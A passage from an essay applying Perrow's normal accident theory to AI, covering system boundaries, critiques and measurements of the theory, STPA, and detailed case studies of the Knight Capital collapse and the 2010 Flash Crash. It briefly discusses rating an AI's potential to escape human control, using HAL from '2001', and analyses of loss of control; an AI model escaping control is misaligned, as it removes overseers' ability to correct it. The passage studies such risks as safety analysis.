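Three different descriptions of a sentencing algorithm could all be accurate at once, because each draws the system's boundary in a different place. The program alone calculates a score too quickly for anyone to intervene. The program and a single court together are slow and loosely coupled. If every court in a country used the same program, one bias could cause a common-mode failure, affecting thousands of defendants before anyone compared enough cases to notice.

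Perrow's distinction between component failures and system accidents has the same difficulty. In a 1999 report on classifying the causes of aviation accidents, Peter Ladkin imagined a fault in the pair of computers that control the Airbus A320's elevators and ailerons (movable surfaces on the tail and wings). Each computer waits for a message from the other before sending its own, so both wait forever. Neither computer has failed by itself. An investigator who counts them as two components will call this an interaction failure, but one who treats the pair as a single component can call it a component failure.

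Which parts belong to a system can also change during a failure. If both of these A320 computers stop working, the computers that normally control the spoilers (panels on top of the wings) take over the elevators. The spoiler computers are then part of the elevator control system, even if an analyst had left them out of it.

Ladkin argued that people choose how to classify a system, but that facts about the system limit which choices are useful. One of his methods for drawing the boundary is to follow the chain of causes that serves a particular goal. For keeping an aircraft at the right altitude, the chain runs from the altitude sensors through the cockpit displays, the pilot's eyes and brain, and the control stick to the elevators. Applied to AI, this method would include everything between a model's output and the harm it might do. It would rule out treating the sentencing program alone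 as the system, because a score harms nobody until a court acts on it.

Boundaries also affect estimates of the worst damage. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component that controls cooling at a nuclear plant. If the component fails and the backup cooling works, the plant loses a day's production. If the backup also fails, the plant may lose its core. If the containment then fails, the meltdown could harm millions of people. The estimate therefore depends on how many safeguards the analyst assumes will hold.

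Even simple products can cause unexpected harm. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a hostile person in control of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, could do a few hundred dollars' worth of damage. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor. Paramedics had to free the person.

### How far to trust the scores

Williams and Yampolskiy use only three levels of coupling because they think finer distinctions would probably be arbitrary, though they also mention a score from 1 to 5. They call the difference between linear and complex interactions "ultimately subjective", because a process that baffles a beginner may seem straightforward to an experienced operator.

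Williams and Yampolskiy also chose the examples and did all the rating themselves, without comparing their results with accident records or with the judgements of other raters, who might well disagree. Hindsight affected at least one case. A separate part of the scheme is for rating the AI itself, including its potential to escape human control. They gave HAL a 2 out of 3 for this because they knew the plot of *2001*. They noted that a fairer score, based on what people knew before the mission, would have been 0, because engineers had called HAL perfectly safe. Anyone rating a new AI product, like those engineers, has to do so without knowing how it will turn out.

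Williams and Yampolskiy did not promise precision. They designed the scheme to direct attention to the relevant properties of a system "without requiring unwieldy amounts of accuracy", and they called for people to try it on real problems. It is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. Without the scores, and with Perrow's meaning of coupling restored, it comes down to four questions about each use of AI:

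1. What is the unit? It should include everything between the AI's output and the possible harm. A single driverless car and a whole fleet may need separate answers, and so may a general-purpose model and each product built on it.
2. How do its parts interact? Opacity matters here, but so do shared components, feedback loops and controls that affect one another.
3. How much slack is there? This depends on how soon an output takes effect, whether anyone is watching, and whether they can stop it, undo it or switch to something else.
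4. What is the worst it can do? The estimate should allow for the backups failing too, and should cover who would be harmed as well as how many.

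## The view that the chart cannot settle where a system belongs

The questions about interactions and slack correspond to Perrow's two axes. A third group of writers doubts that anyone can answer them firmly enough to place a system in a single cell. Most are safety researchers who wrote about refineries, aircraft carriers and spacecraft. Some reject Perrow's theory almost entirely, while others accept the axes but reject the placements.

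### Axes without units

In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Hopkins complained that Perrow's concepts are too vague to show which accidents the theory covers, and that Perrow gave no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling. Perrow lists signs of each, but doesn't say how many signs make a system complex, or how to weigh a missing buffer against a fixed order of steps. So two careful people could agree on every fact about a plant and still put it in different cells of the chart.

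In a footnote to the chart, Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some positions from a rough idea of how often each system had system accidents. If air traffic control had few such accidents, he might have assumed that it could not be very complex or tightly coupled, and then looked for evidence of that. He wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity" without new systems and more rigorous data. Someone placing a new use of AI usually has no long accident record, and so depends even more on the vague definitions.

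Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), called Perrow's placements arbitrary. Perrow gave every system in an industry the same position, although engineers largely choose how complex and tightly coupled each design is. For example, he put space missions in the dangerous quadrant, but Leveson and colleagues say spacecraft designs are very conservative and loosely coupled. By the same reasoning, "driverless cars" is too broad a category to place at a single point on the chart.

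One of their own examples makes the spacecraft case less clear. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent, the movement produced a false signal, which engineers had expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed. Every part worked as specified, but nobody had thought about the legs and the engine software together. An unplanned interaction that destroys a spacecraft before anyone can step in is very close to what Perrow meant by complexity and tight coupling. It falls outside his definition of a system accident only because no part failed.

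Leveson and colleagues also compared the chart with accident rates. Nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash, yet Perrow put both in the dangerous quadrant. He put mining outside it, although mining has a long history of accidents. The comparison is weaker than it looks because total accident rates include component failures, and Perrow expected system accidents to be rare even in the dangerous quadrant. Leveson and colleagues also cite the high accident rates of chemical plants to dispute his placement of manufacturing, but he had placed chemical plants separately, next to nuclear plants.

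Part of the disagreement is about what "coupling" means. Engineers usually define it as the degree to which parts depend on each other, and Bianchi and colleagues used the term this way, as did Williams and Yampolskiy. Coupling in this sense produces complexity, so the two axes are not independent. Engineers also distinguish coupling through timing, data, control and physical structure, which Perrow's chart combines into one axis.

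### Two attempts at measurement

Frederick Wolf set out to test the theory in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), which noted that very few people had done so since 1984. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, describes how Wolf treated a refinery as a network. The links were pipes, and the nodes were the points where pipes and processing units met, and where staff monitored and controlled flow, pressure and temperature. From the numbers of units, links and nodes, Wolf calculated an index of how many different states the refinery could be in. Complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions.

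Wolf's *Normal accident theory validated* (2002) examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that a refinery's resources were related to how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. If there were no real relationship, one that strong would appear by chance only about once in a hundred times. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the industrial process. If so, two refineries with identical equipment could belong at different heights on the chart because one had more money and staff to spare.

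Wolf's results are fairly good evidence that the axes matter, but they don't validate the chart. All the plants were in one industry, so the comparison cannot show whether Perrow was right to call universities complex and dams linear. The index also rises with the size of a refinery, and a larger refinery has more places to leak even if its parts interact simply. Some of the releases and fires were probably component failures. No one can apply an index of pipes and processing units to a hospital or a chatbot, either.

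Sammarco, who worked on mining safety, wanted a measure suited to computer systems, and tested it on a simulated system for controlling office lights. Thirty-two volunteers from a US government safety institute each carried out three sets of tasks on a more complex version and a simpler one. They then rated how predictable the system was, how easily they could see what it was doing, and how usable it was. Median predictability scores were 2.4 to 2.7 out of 5 for the complex version and 4.3 to 5 for the simpler one.

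Sammarco also drew a diagram of which inputs affected which outputs, and calculated 15 measures from it, such as the number of independent paths through the system. Five of these were correlated with the volunteers' ratings, though only one correlation was above 0.32. All 15 measures concerned interactions, so the experiment did not measure coupling. The method also starts from written requirements for how a system should respond to its inputs, which are hard to supply when part of the system learned its behaviour from data. Sammarco warned that nobody could predict outcomes from the measures alone.

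### Whether safeguards make matters worse

Perrow could be right that accidents are inevitable in any system that really is complex and tightly coupled, even if he put many systems in the wrong place on the chart. As Leveson and colleagues read him, he believed this because safeguards add parts, which make a system more complex.

There is good evidence that safety devices can cause accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the partial meltdown of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium inside the reactor as an extra safety feature, and the meltdown happened when it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant.

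Backups can also make people overconfident. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second rubber O-ring to provide a seal if the first failed. The people who approved its launch in cold weather relied partly on that second ring, but when the first failed, it caused the second to fail too. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives a more recent example, in which a badly formatted update to popular security software crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

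Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's argument about redundancy, the use of duplicate parts or checks, but deny that it covers every remedy. They consider redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can often remove the hazard instead, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. They can separate parts that don't need to affect each other, or shape connectors so that a worker cannot join the wrong wires. They can also install interlocks, which prevent dangerous combinations, such as the power being on while the door to a high-power source is open. Designers also don't have to foresee every accident, since, as Dulac and colleagues point out, lifeboats are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

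The claim that Perrow considered only redundancy is too strong, because he also credited redesign with making some technologies, such as air traffic control and aircraft engines, more linear or more loosely coupled. Some alternatives to redundancy also add parts. An interlock needs a sensor or switch that can fail, and the zirconium at Fermi was added as protection, not as a spare copy of another part. But removing a hazard or an unnecessary connection leaves fewer ways for things to interact, so Perrow's argument gives no reason to expect new accidents from it. His pessimism is justified for a design that must remain complex and tightly coupled, but not for every possible design of a technology.

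Designers sometimes have strong reasons to keep a complex, tightly coupled system, since a linear, loosely coupled one is often less efficient. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. They add that engineers cannot decide alone how much risk to accept for better performance, because that question is partly moral and political.

AI developers face the same choice when they add a filter or a second model to check the first model's output. *Unsafe at any AUC* sides with Leveson, arguing that extra controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. Controls added afterwards tend to stop matching the system as it changes. Redesigning the system to eliminate a hazard is better still, because it can reduce both risk and complexity.

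### Organisations with very few accidents

High-reliability researchers have a different objection to Perrow, which is that some organisations already run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Their main evidence comes from two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. People in these organisations knew their equipment thoroughly and paid close attention to small failures. On the carriers, at least three people controlled the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing.

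Leveson and colleagues reply that most of these systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors that do not interact, and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send planes elsewhere. Dulac and colleagues add that the high-reliability researchers describe people who "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Systems that people understand this well do not have complex interactions in Perrow's sense.

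The sailor's power to abort a landing depends on the same simplicity. There is usually little traffic around a carrier, so aborting is almost always safe. At busy airports, pilots who aborted landings have come too close to aircraft taking off on another runway.

This reply is persuasive for carriers and air traffic control, where Leveson and colleagues identify specific sources of slack. It is less persuasive for electricity grids, which Perrow himself considered tightly coupled. It also shows how far experts can disagree about a single part of the chart:

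| Source | What it places | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrow's chart | Airways | Linear | Tight |
| Perrow's encyclopedia entry | Air transport system | Complex | Tight |
| High-reliability researchers | US air traffic control | Complex | Tight |
| Leveson and colleagues | US air traffic control | Not complex | Loose |

Some of this disagreement may come from different units of analysis, since the air transport system includes aircraft as well as the people who direct them. But the last two rows concern the same organisation, and the two groups still reach opposite conclusions.

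If every organisation with a good safety record were reclassified in this way as loosely coupled, nobody could produce a counterexample to Perrow's theory. Leveson and colleagues largely avoid this problem because anyone could have checked the spacing between aircraft without knowing the accident rate.

The high-reliability evidence also has weaknesses. Researchers chose organisations with good records and then described their habits, which does not show that the habits produced the records. Dulac and colleagues doubt that all the records are good, since carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities. The organisations also had stable technology and few goals that conflicted with safety. AI companies change their products often and compete to sell them, so they may find the same practices harder to adopt.

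Fast-changing software offers at least one partial precedent, site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep online services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and engineers can delay the launch of new features once a service exceeds that limit. *Unsafe at any AUC* credits this discipline with high reliability in complex systems that keep changing. However, the main purpose of site reliability engineering is to keep services available, and a service that is always available can still do harm.

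### What a safe record can prove

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, concluded that Perrow's theory does not appear to be falsifiable, because a system that has never had a normal accident could still have one tomorrow, however long it has run. Another reason is that analysts can often choose whether a particular event counts as a normal accident by changing where they draw the system's boundary, as Ladkin's example of the two A320 computers also suggests. The theory's founding case is open to dispute too. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, contrasted Perrow's technological explanation with another approach to major accidents.

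To illustrate the first problem, suppose a system has the same chance of a serious accident every year. If the chance is 5 percent, the system has less than a 5 percent chance of getting through 60 years without one, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the true risk is lower. If the chance is 1 percent, it will get through 60 years about 55 percent of the time, and if the chance is 0.1 percent, about 94 percent of the time. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish the last two cases, although one is ten times as dangerous as the other. Perrow's theory does not specify a rate, so a system with any of these risks could belong in the dangerous quadrant.

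A safe record can also mislead the people who run a system. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for what happened at NASA before the loss of *Challenger*. People repeatedly broke a safety norm without a disaster and gradually came to see the practice as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that the same thing is now happening in AI development. This pattern is a good reason not to treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety, but it cannot by itself show that a practice is dangerous. To show that, engineers at NASA could point to the temperature range the rockets had been built for. Showing that a practice is dangerous in an AI product requires a similar standard, preferably one that its developers wrote down before they had a reason to relax it.

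Silvast and Kelman's conclusion applies most clearly to claims about a single system. Claims about many similar systems are easier to test. Wolf, for example, could have found that complex refineries had no more accidents than simple ones, which would have counted against Perrow. An equivalent test for AI would compare many deployments that do similar work but differ in complexity or slack, and count their accidents in the same way.

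### What a position on the chart is good for

A system's position on the chart does not give the probability of an accident. This seriously limits its use to a regulator who must decide whether a system's benefits justify its risks, and Hopkins considered the theory of very limited use for policy. The theory also covers only system accidents, which he regarded as a very small category, so an AI application in the safest cell may still hurt people through an ordinary, foreseeable fault.

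The chart can still help people notice hidden connections and missing slack, and rank uses that share a hazard. For example, someone could compare two ways of controlling the same chemical reactor and prefer the one that leaves more time to intervene. Leveson and colleagues point out that likelihood means little until we ask "likelihood of what?", so comparing a reactor with a bakery is much less useful.

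A rough position may also help people choose a method of analysis. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Perrow's theory to recommend traditional risk management where harm follows a linear path, and methods that examine the whole system where the path is non-linear, with feedback loops or cascading failures. One of these methods is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on Leveson's work.

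STPA starts with the losses people want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They look for ways a controller could do the wrong thing, often because its information no longer matches reality. For the Mars Polar Lander, the loss would be a crash, and the hazardous state would be that the engines were off while the craft was still well above the ground. The software controlled the engines and relied on signals from the legs, so an analyst would ask what else could produce those signals before landing.

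The same approach can include managers and regulators. Leveson and colleagues used it to model NASA's plans for returning people to the Moon. In the model, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because it caused extra rework, and made the design much less safe. A point on Perrow's chart could not have given managers that comparison.

Several recent papers apply these ideas to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) offers a framework for people responsible for the safety of systems that include AI. It cites an earlier STPA analysis of an AI system, which identified causes that less structured methods may miss, but acknowledges that no method is guaranteed to find every hazard. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the *International AI Safety Report* for mentioning system safety in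 one section but omitting it from the executive summary and recommendations.

It is uncertain whether Leveson's methods will work as well for AI as they have for spacecraft. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that developers often use examples rather than explicit rules to specify what an AI system should do, so the methods may need to change. It also warns that a more detailed analysis can increase the risk that people wrongly assume a system is safe because it passed.

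## Algorithmic trading: does machine speed make a system tightly coupled?

Computer programs now do much of the buying and selling on the major stock and futures exchanges. People usually cite the Flash Crash of 2010 and the collapse of Knight Capital in 2012 as evidence that automated trading belongs in the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. The programs at the centre of both accidents followed rules that people had written, not strategies learned from data, so the accidents are evidence about fast automation in general, and about AI only by extension.

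An exchange keeps an electronic order book, a running list of offers to buy or sell. Trading programs monitor the book and respond when it changes. A simple program might detect a growing number of orders to buy a share, buy some itself, and sell after the price has risen. Its orders also appear in the book, and competitors' programs react to them. The fastest programs respond within millionths or billionths of a second. Programs also link one market to another. When the price of futures on a share index (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) falls on an exchange in Illinois, the shares tend to fall in New Jersey a few milliseconds later, about the time the signal takes to arrive.

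In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) argue that automated markets are both complex and tightly coupled. They and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 trading firms, exchanges, regulators and other institutions between 2017 and 2020. Their case for complexity is good. The United States has 13 national stock exchanges and more than 40 other places to trade, and the programs that use them react to each other in ways nobody planned. Min and Borch compare this to Perrow's military early-warning systems, in which two opponents watch each other. In *Beyond the Flash Crash*, Kumiega, Sterijevski and Van Vliet (2016) add that firms keep their programs secret and that someone changes part of the network every day.

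The case for tight coupling is less straightforward. Min and Borch argue that each program's output is another program's input, and that events move too fast for people to step in. Perrow counted such connections under complexity rather than coupling. Time to step in is a form of slack, which does bear on coupling, but how much slack exists depends on whether the system is a single firm or the whole market. A trading firm can switch off its own programs, but the thousands of traders in a market cannot see or stop each other's.

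### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after its software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the accident back nine years. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

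The fault was in a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to different exchanges. The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had traded all the shares the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software without checking whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it wrote new code to replace Power Peg, so that customers could join a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

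When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made things worse by starting Power Peg on those servers too. From 212 small customer orders, the router generated 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

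Much of this resembles Three Mile Island. Mistakes from different years combined in a way nobody expected, and the staff made the problem worse because they had only indirect information. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alarms and people generally didn't read them. The main monitoring screen showed a very large position building up in one account, but not the account's $2 million limit. Because the account held positions from several sources, the staff could not quickly work out where this one had come from.

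But the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident, as could a procedure for acting on the emails. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after the market opened and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking what else might send out wrong orders. So the accident had the unexpected interactions of a system accident, but it is poor evidence that such accidents happen even under good management. It also fails Perrow's later test, which requires everyone to have tried very hard to play safe.

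The router was also less tightly coupled than its speed suggests. Knight could have disconnected it from the exchanges at any point in those 45 minutes, but had no automatic cut-off and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The trades were much harder to reverse. According to *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System* (Lo, 2017), Knight could not void most of them and had to sell at market prices, which wiped out its capital. A competitor later bought the firm.

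### The Flash Crash, May 6, 2010

Share prices were already falling on May 6, 2010, because investors worried about government debt in Europe. Then, within 20 minutes, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000 before returning to normal. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the official investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets.

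At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms that buy and sell very rapidly but hold little at any one time, probably bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster and finished in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts through a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

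The high-frequency traders then passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Trading was heavy, but hardly anyone else wanted to buy. Offers to buy in the E-Mini order book had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to about $58 million. The price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. It started to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

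By then a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had stopped, as designed, because prices had moved too far. People at these firms had to decide whether their data were wrong, how much more they could afford to lose, and whether something terrible had happened that they hadn't heard about yet. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. With few genuine offers left, some orders met stub quotes, which are placeholder prices far from the real one, and shares sold for as little as a penny. Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, post stub quotes to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price. Most prices had recovered by about 3:00 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level.

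The Flash Crash comes much closer than Knight to being a system accident. Most of the programs worked as their owners intended, and the harm came from their combination. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart*, a statement on the official report, that "there was no one culprit". Perrow's definition requires failures to interact, and at least two events could count as failures. The mutual fund company had chosen a program that ignored price on a day when the market was already under stress, and the New York Stock Exchange's computers were sending late data.

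The case became less clear in 2015, when US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the price of E-Minis by placing orders he intended to cancel. They alleged that his orders made up 20 to 29 percent of the offers to sell in the E-Mini order book for more than two hours on the day of the crash. As Lo points out, adding to the imbalance would have made a crash more likely even without fraudulent intent. But manipulation that lasted for hours does not by itself explain why the price collapsed within a few minutes, which still requires the feedback between the selling program and the high-frequency traders.

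### Speed and slack

A market has several kinds of slack that do not depend on how quickly a person can react. The offers to buy waiting in the order book are a buffer that absorbs a large sale before it moves the price very far. Other exchanges are substitutes for one that fails. The New York Stock Exchange stopped working for three and a half hours in July 2015, but Kumiega and colleagues report that the outage had little effect because traders could immediately send their orders elsewhere.

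The market had plenty of both kinds of slack on an ordinary day, but they ran short in the Flash Crash, when everybody needed them at once. The buffer of E-Mini offers shrank by about 99 percent. Traders diverted orders from the New York exchange to its rival Nasdaq, but according to Min and Borch, the extra orders overwhelmed Nasdaq's systems and added to the confusion.

Trading halts show that a very fast system can still be stopped. The five-second pause in E-Minis was an extremely long time for programs that react in microseconds, and it was long enough for buyers to return. But earlier halts in individual shares on the New York Stock Exchange had not calmed the market. Regulators later introduced a five-minute pause across all US markets for any covered share whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. It is uncertain how much slack such measures add. Bloomfield and Wetherilt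 (2012), in *Computer trading and systemic risk*, compared them with the systems that automatically shut down nuclear reactors. Nuclear engineers specify how often a shutdown system may fail when needed and how often it may operate when it isn't. Bloomfield and Wetherilt found no formal equivalent for the controls in financial markets.

Cancelling trades also provides slack, although it helped more after the crash than during it. Some firms hesitated to keep trading partly because they did not know which trades the exchanges would cancel. A firm that had bought shares and sold them again might have only one of the two trades cancelled, leaving it with a position it did not want. So although cancellation made the damage easier to undo, the prospect of it probably also reduced the number of buyers in the market.

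Markets can be tightly coupled without being fast. Over four days in August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by statistical methods suffered record losses, and some lost 10 to 30 percent of their value in a week. Lo and a colleague proposed that at least one large fund had to sell its shares quickly. In their account, the falling prices caused losses at other funds with similar shares, which then had to sell too and pushed prices down further. The affected funds would not comment publicly, and the explanation relies on a simulation of how such funds trade. If this explanation is right, the funds' managers had days to think but few alternatives to selling.

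The stock market is therefore complex, but its coupling varies. It is fairly loosely coupled on most days and can become tightly coupled for a few minutes or several days when many participants need to do the same thing. High speed makes those episodes harder to interrupt, but it creates them only when there is also a shortage of buyers, substitutes or time to wait.

### When every firm stops at once

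A firm can use up the market's slack by being careful. Min and Borch studied a careful firm, Tyler Capital in London, which had about 50 staff and traded mainly on the futures exchange in Illinois. They interviewed 18 people, visited three times for a couple of days each, and read internal incident reports.

In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that connected Tyler Capital to the exchange. The network company had placed the cables far apart so that one accident would not break both. Tyler Capital's trading system kept working because it ran on a server inside the exchange's data centre, but the staff in London could no longer monitor it properly. They tried a slower tool that the exchange provided and found it inadequate. Within 30 minutes of learning about the problem, they had used the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders,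 and left the market. They did this because they could not monitor the system well enough, whereas most firms would use the switch when they were losing money.

Min and Borch present this as an example of the habits that researchers admire in high-reliability organizations. They also note that half an hour is slow, given that Knight collapsed in 45 minutes, so a firm may need automatic safeguards as well as good staff.

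Problems arise when many firms stop trading at once. Trading firms receive price data directly from each exchange and also from a slower public feed, and they compare the two to catch errors. During the Flash Crash, the New York exchange's direct feed was late by about 0.008 seconds on average, but its public data for several stocks were late by more than 20 seconds. Because the two sources no longer matched, many firms' programs stopped trading, as designed. This protected each firm from bad data but removed buyers from the market while prices were falling. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if a price falls to a set level, can have a similar effect. One firm's sale can lower the price enough to trigger another firm's stop-loss order, and nobody can see these orders beforehand.

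A kill switch can thus loosen coupling for a firm while tightening it for the market. Min and Borch base this argument on the record of the Flash Crash, not on their fieldwork, and they don't suggest that Tyler Capital's withdrawal in 2017 disturbed anyone else. The official investigators thought that pauses caused by mismatched data had not played a dominant role in the crash, although later researchers disagreed. The broader point is better supported, because the investigators concluded that a crisis can develop when many participants withdraw at the same time.

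One possible remedy is to require market makers to keep trading when prices are falling. When Min and Borch wrote, the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives (contracts such as futures) to be present for only half of a normal trading day. An exchange in Amsterdam had the same rule, but excused them when prices were extremely volatile. Min and Borch favour stronger obligations, but accept that a firm in Tyler Capital's position still needs to be able to stop trading. Regulators would have to decide how much risk a firm should accept to preserve the market's slack.

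### Whether markets have become safer

Kumiega and colleagues, who approach markets as engineers, argue that the risk from faults in market design "has never been lower". They estimated the error rate from a quick news search, which turned up 31 possible mishaps worldwide in the year to July 2012. Assuming 10,000 bad messages per mishap and five large exchanges that each handle 300 million messages a day, they calculated that fewer than one message in a million was wrong. They also counted how often participants used a procedure for routing orders around a malfunctioning exchange. In Nasdaq data, its use fell sharply between 2010 and 2014, though the number of transactions did not.

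The second piece of evidence is better than the first, which Kumiega and colleagues call a back-of-the-napkin calculation, but both mainly measure whether individual parts work. The orders to sell 75,000 E-Minis were all valid, so they would add nothing to the error rate, although they helped set off the worst accident of the period. Kumiega and colleagues acknowledge that mishaps can arise from unexpected interactions between parts that are safe on their own, and they want regulators to simulate the whole market before changing its rules.

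Lo came to nearly the opposite conclusion a year later, writing that system-wide breakdowns seemed to be happening more often. His evidence is a list of memorable failures, which cannot establish a rate either. One failure on the list is hard to blame on a faulty part. In October 2014, the price of US government bonds shot up and fell back within minutes, and six months later the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had still not settled on a cause.

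The two views are compatible if the parts have become more reliable while their interactions remain hard to predict. Studies that Min and Borch cite found an average of about 14 very small flash crashes per trading day. These crashes are a little like the many harmless system accidents that Perrow estimated for nuclear plants, and they suggest that unexpected interactions are common but that the market normally recovers. Unlike a damaged aircraft, a market has a mechanism that helps it recover. Lo explains that when a price is clearly wrong, someone can make money by trading against it, which pushes the price back towards normal.

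### What machine learning and language models change

At most firms in 2020, people still wrote the rules that trading programs followed, but Tyler Capital had switched entirely to machine learning in 2014, and its system devised trading strategies from data. Such a system makes a market more complex, because even the firm that owns it may not know how it will react to conditions unlike those in its training data. Machine learning does not by itself make the market more tightly coupled, because exchanges can pause trading or cancel trades whether or not a person wrote the strategy.

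In 2018 Tyler Capital hired a US law firm to help it rehearse a disaster. In the scenario, several failures caused the system's strategies to interact badly, build up huge positions and set off a panic while the usual monitoring was out of action. Staff had to relax some of the system's controls to make the scenario possible. The law firm concluded that the protections were "extremely strong". That is encouraging for the dangers the participants could imagine, but system accidents come from combinations that nobody has thought of.

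Learning systems may also change too quickly for safety tests to keep up. Bloomfield and Wetherilt note that a nuclear plant revises its procedures over months and its equipment over years, while trading programs adapt much faster. They add that nuclear engineers can design a good shutdown system because they can observe the state of the reactor. But experts disagree about whether markets show recognisable warning signs before a crash. If machine learning makes traders' reactions less familiar, past crashes will be less useful for identifying those signs.

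The interviews at trading firms ended in December 2020, too early to show how the language models of 2025 and 2026 affect markets. These models take far longer than a few microseconds to answer, so they are better suited to slower work, such as interpreting news or choosing which shares to hold. The losses of August 2007 suggest that slower work is not necessarily safe. If the models at many funds interpreted the same news in the same way, the funds could buy similar shares and later all need to sell them. The danger would be greater if many of the funds relied on one model.

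Language models can also affect trading by writing software. Knight's accident began with code that nobody had retested and an installation that nobody had checked. A firm that uses AI to change its trading software more often will have more chances to make this kind of mistake, unless it also improves its testing. The SEC's findings suggest starting with a check that compares the orders leaving a system with those that entered it and automatically stops the system if they don't match.

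### Financial losses and catastrophic potential

The Flash Crash briefly removed about $1 trillion from the value of US markets, but the main share indices ended the day only about 3 percent lower. Knight's accident ruined the firm, and some other traders got better or worse prices than they should have. Neither accident killed anyone, and automated trading does not meet Perrow's standard for catastrophic potential, wherever it belongs on the two axes.

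That standard counts deaths and contamination, so it leaves out some serious harm. Many of the trades at absurd prices in the Flash Crash came from ordinary investors, who had no more control over the system than passengers have over an aircraft. Bloomfield and Wetherilt warn that a failure of computerised markets could severely disrupt financial services and possibly the wider economy. They also found that the nuclear industry sets numerical targets for the risks it will tolerate, whereas finance had none for market crashes. Without such a target, it is hard to say how much financial damage would justify restricting a kind of trading.

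The 2008 financial crisis shows how large that damage can be, but Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, denied that his theory explained it. He agreed that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but he blamed powerful people in finance, who changed institutions for their own benefit knowing this could harm their firms, their clients and the public. In his view, complexity and coupling made the deception easier and spread the consequences further.

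If Perrow was right, the worst financial disaster of recent decades shows that a complex, tightly coupled financial system can magnify deliberate wrongdoing. In that case, it was not a normal accident, and it does not show that a malfunction in automated trading would do comparable damage. Regulators can respond to wrongdoing by punishing the people responsible, but that would not have been enough after the Flash Crash, because the programs would still have reacted to each other in the same way.

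## Electric grids and pipelines: does machine-learning control change a system that is already tightly coupled?

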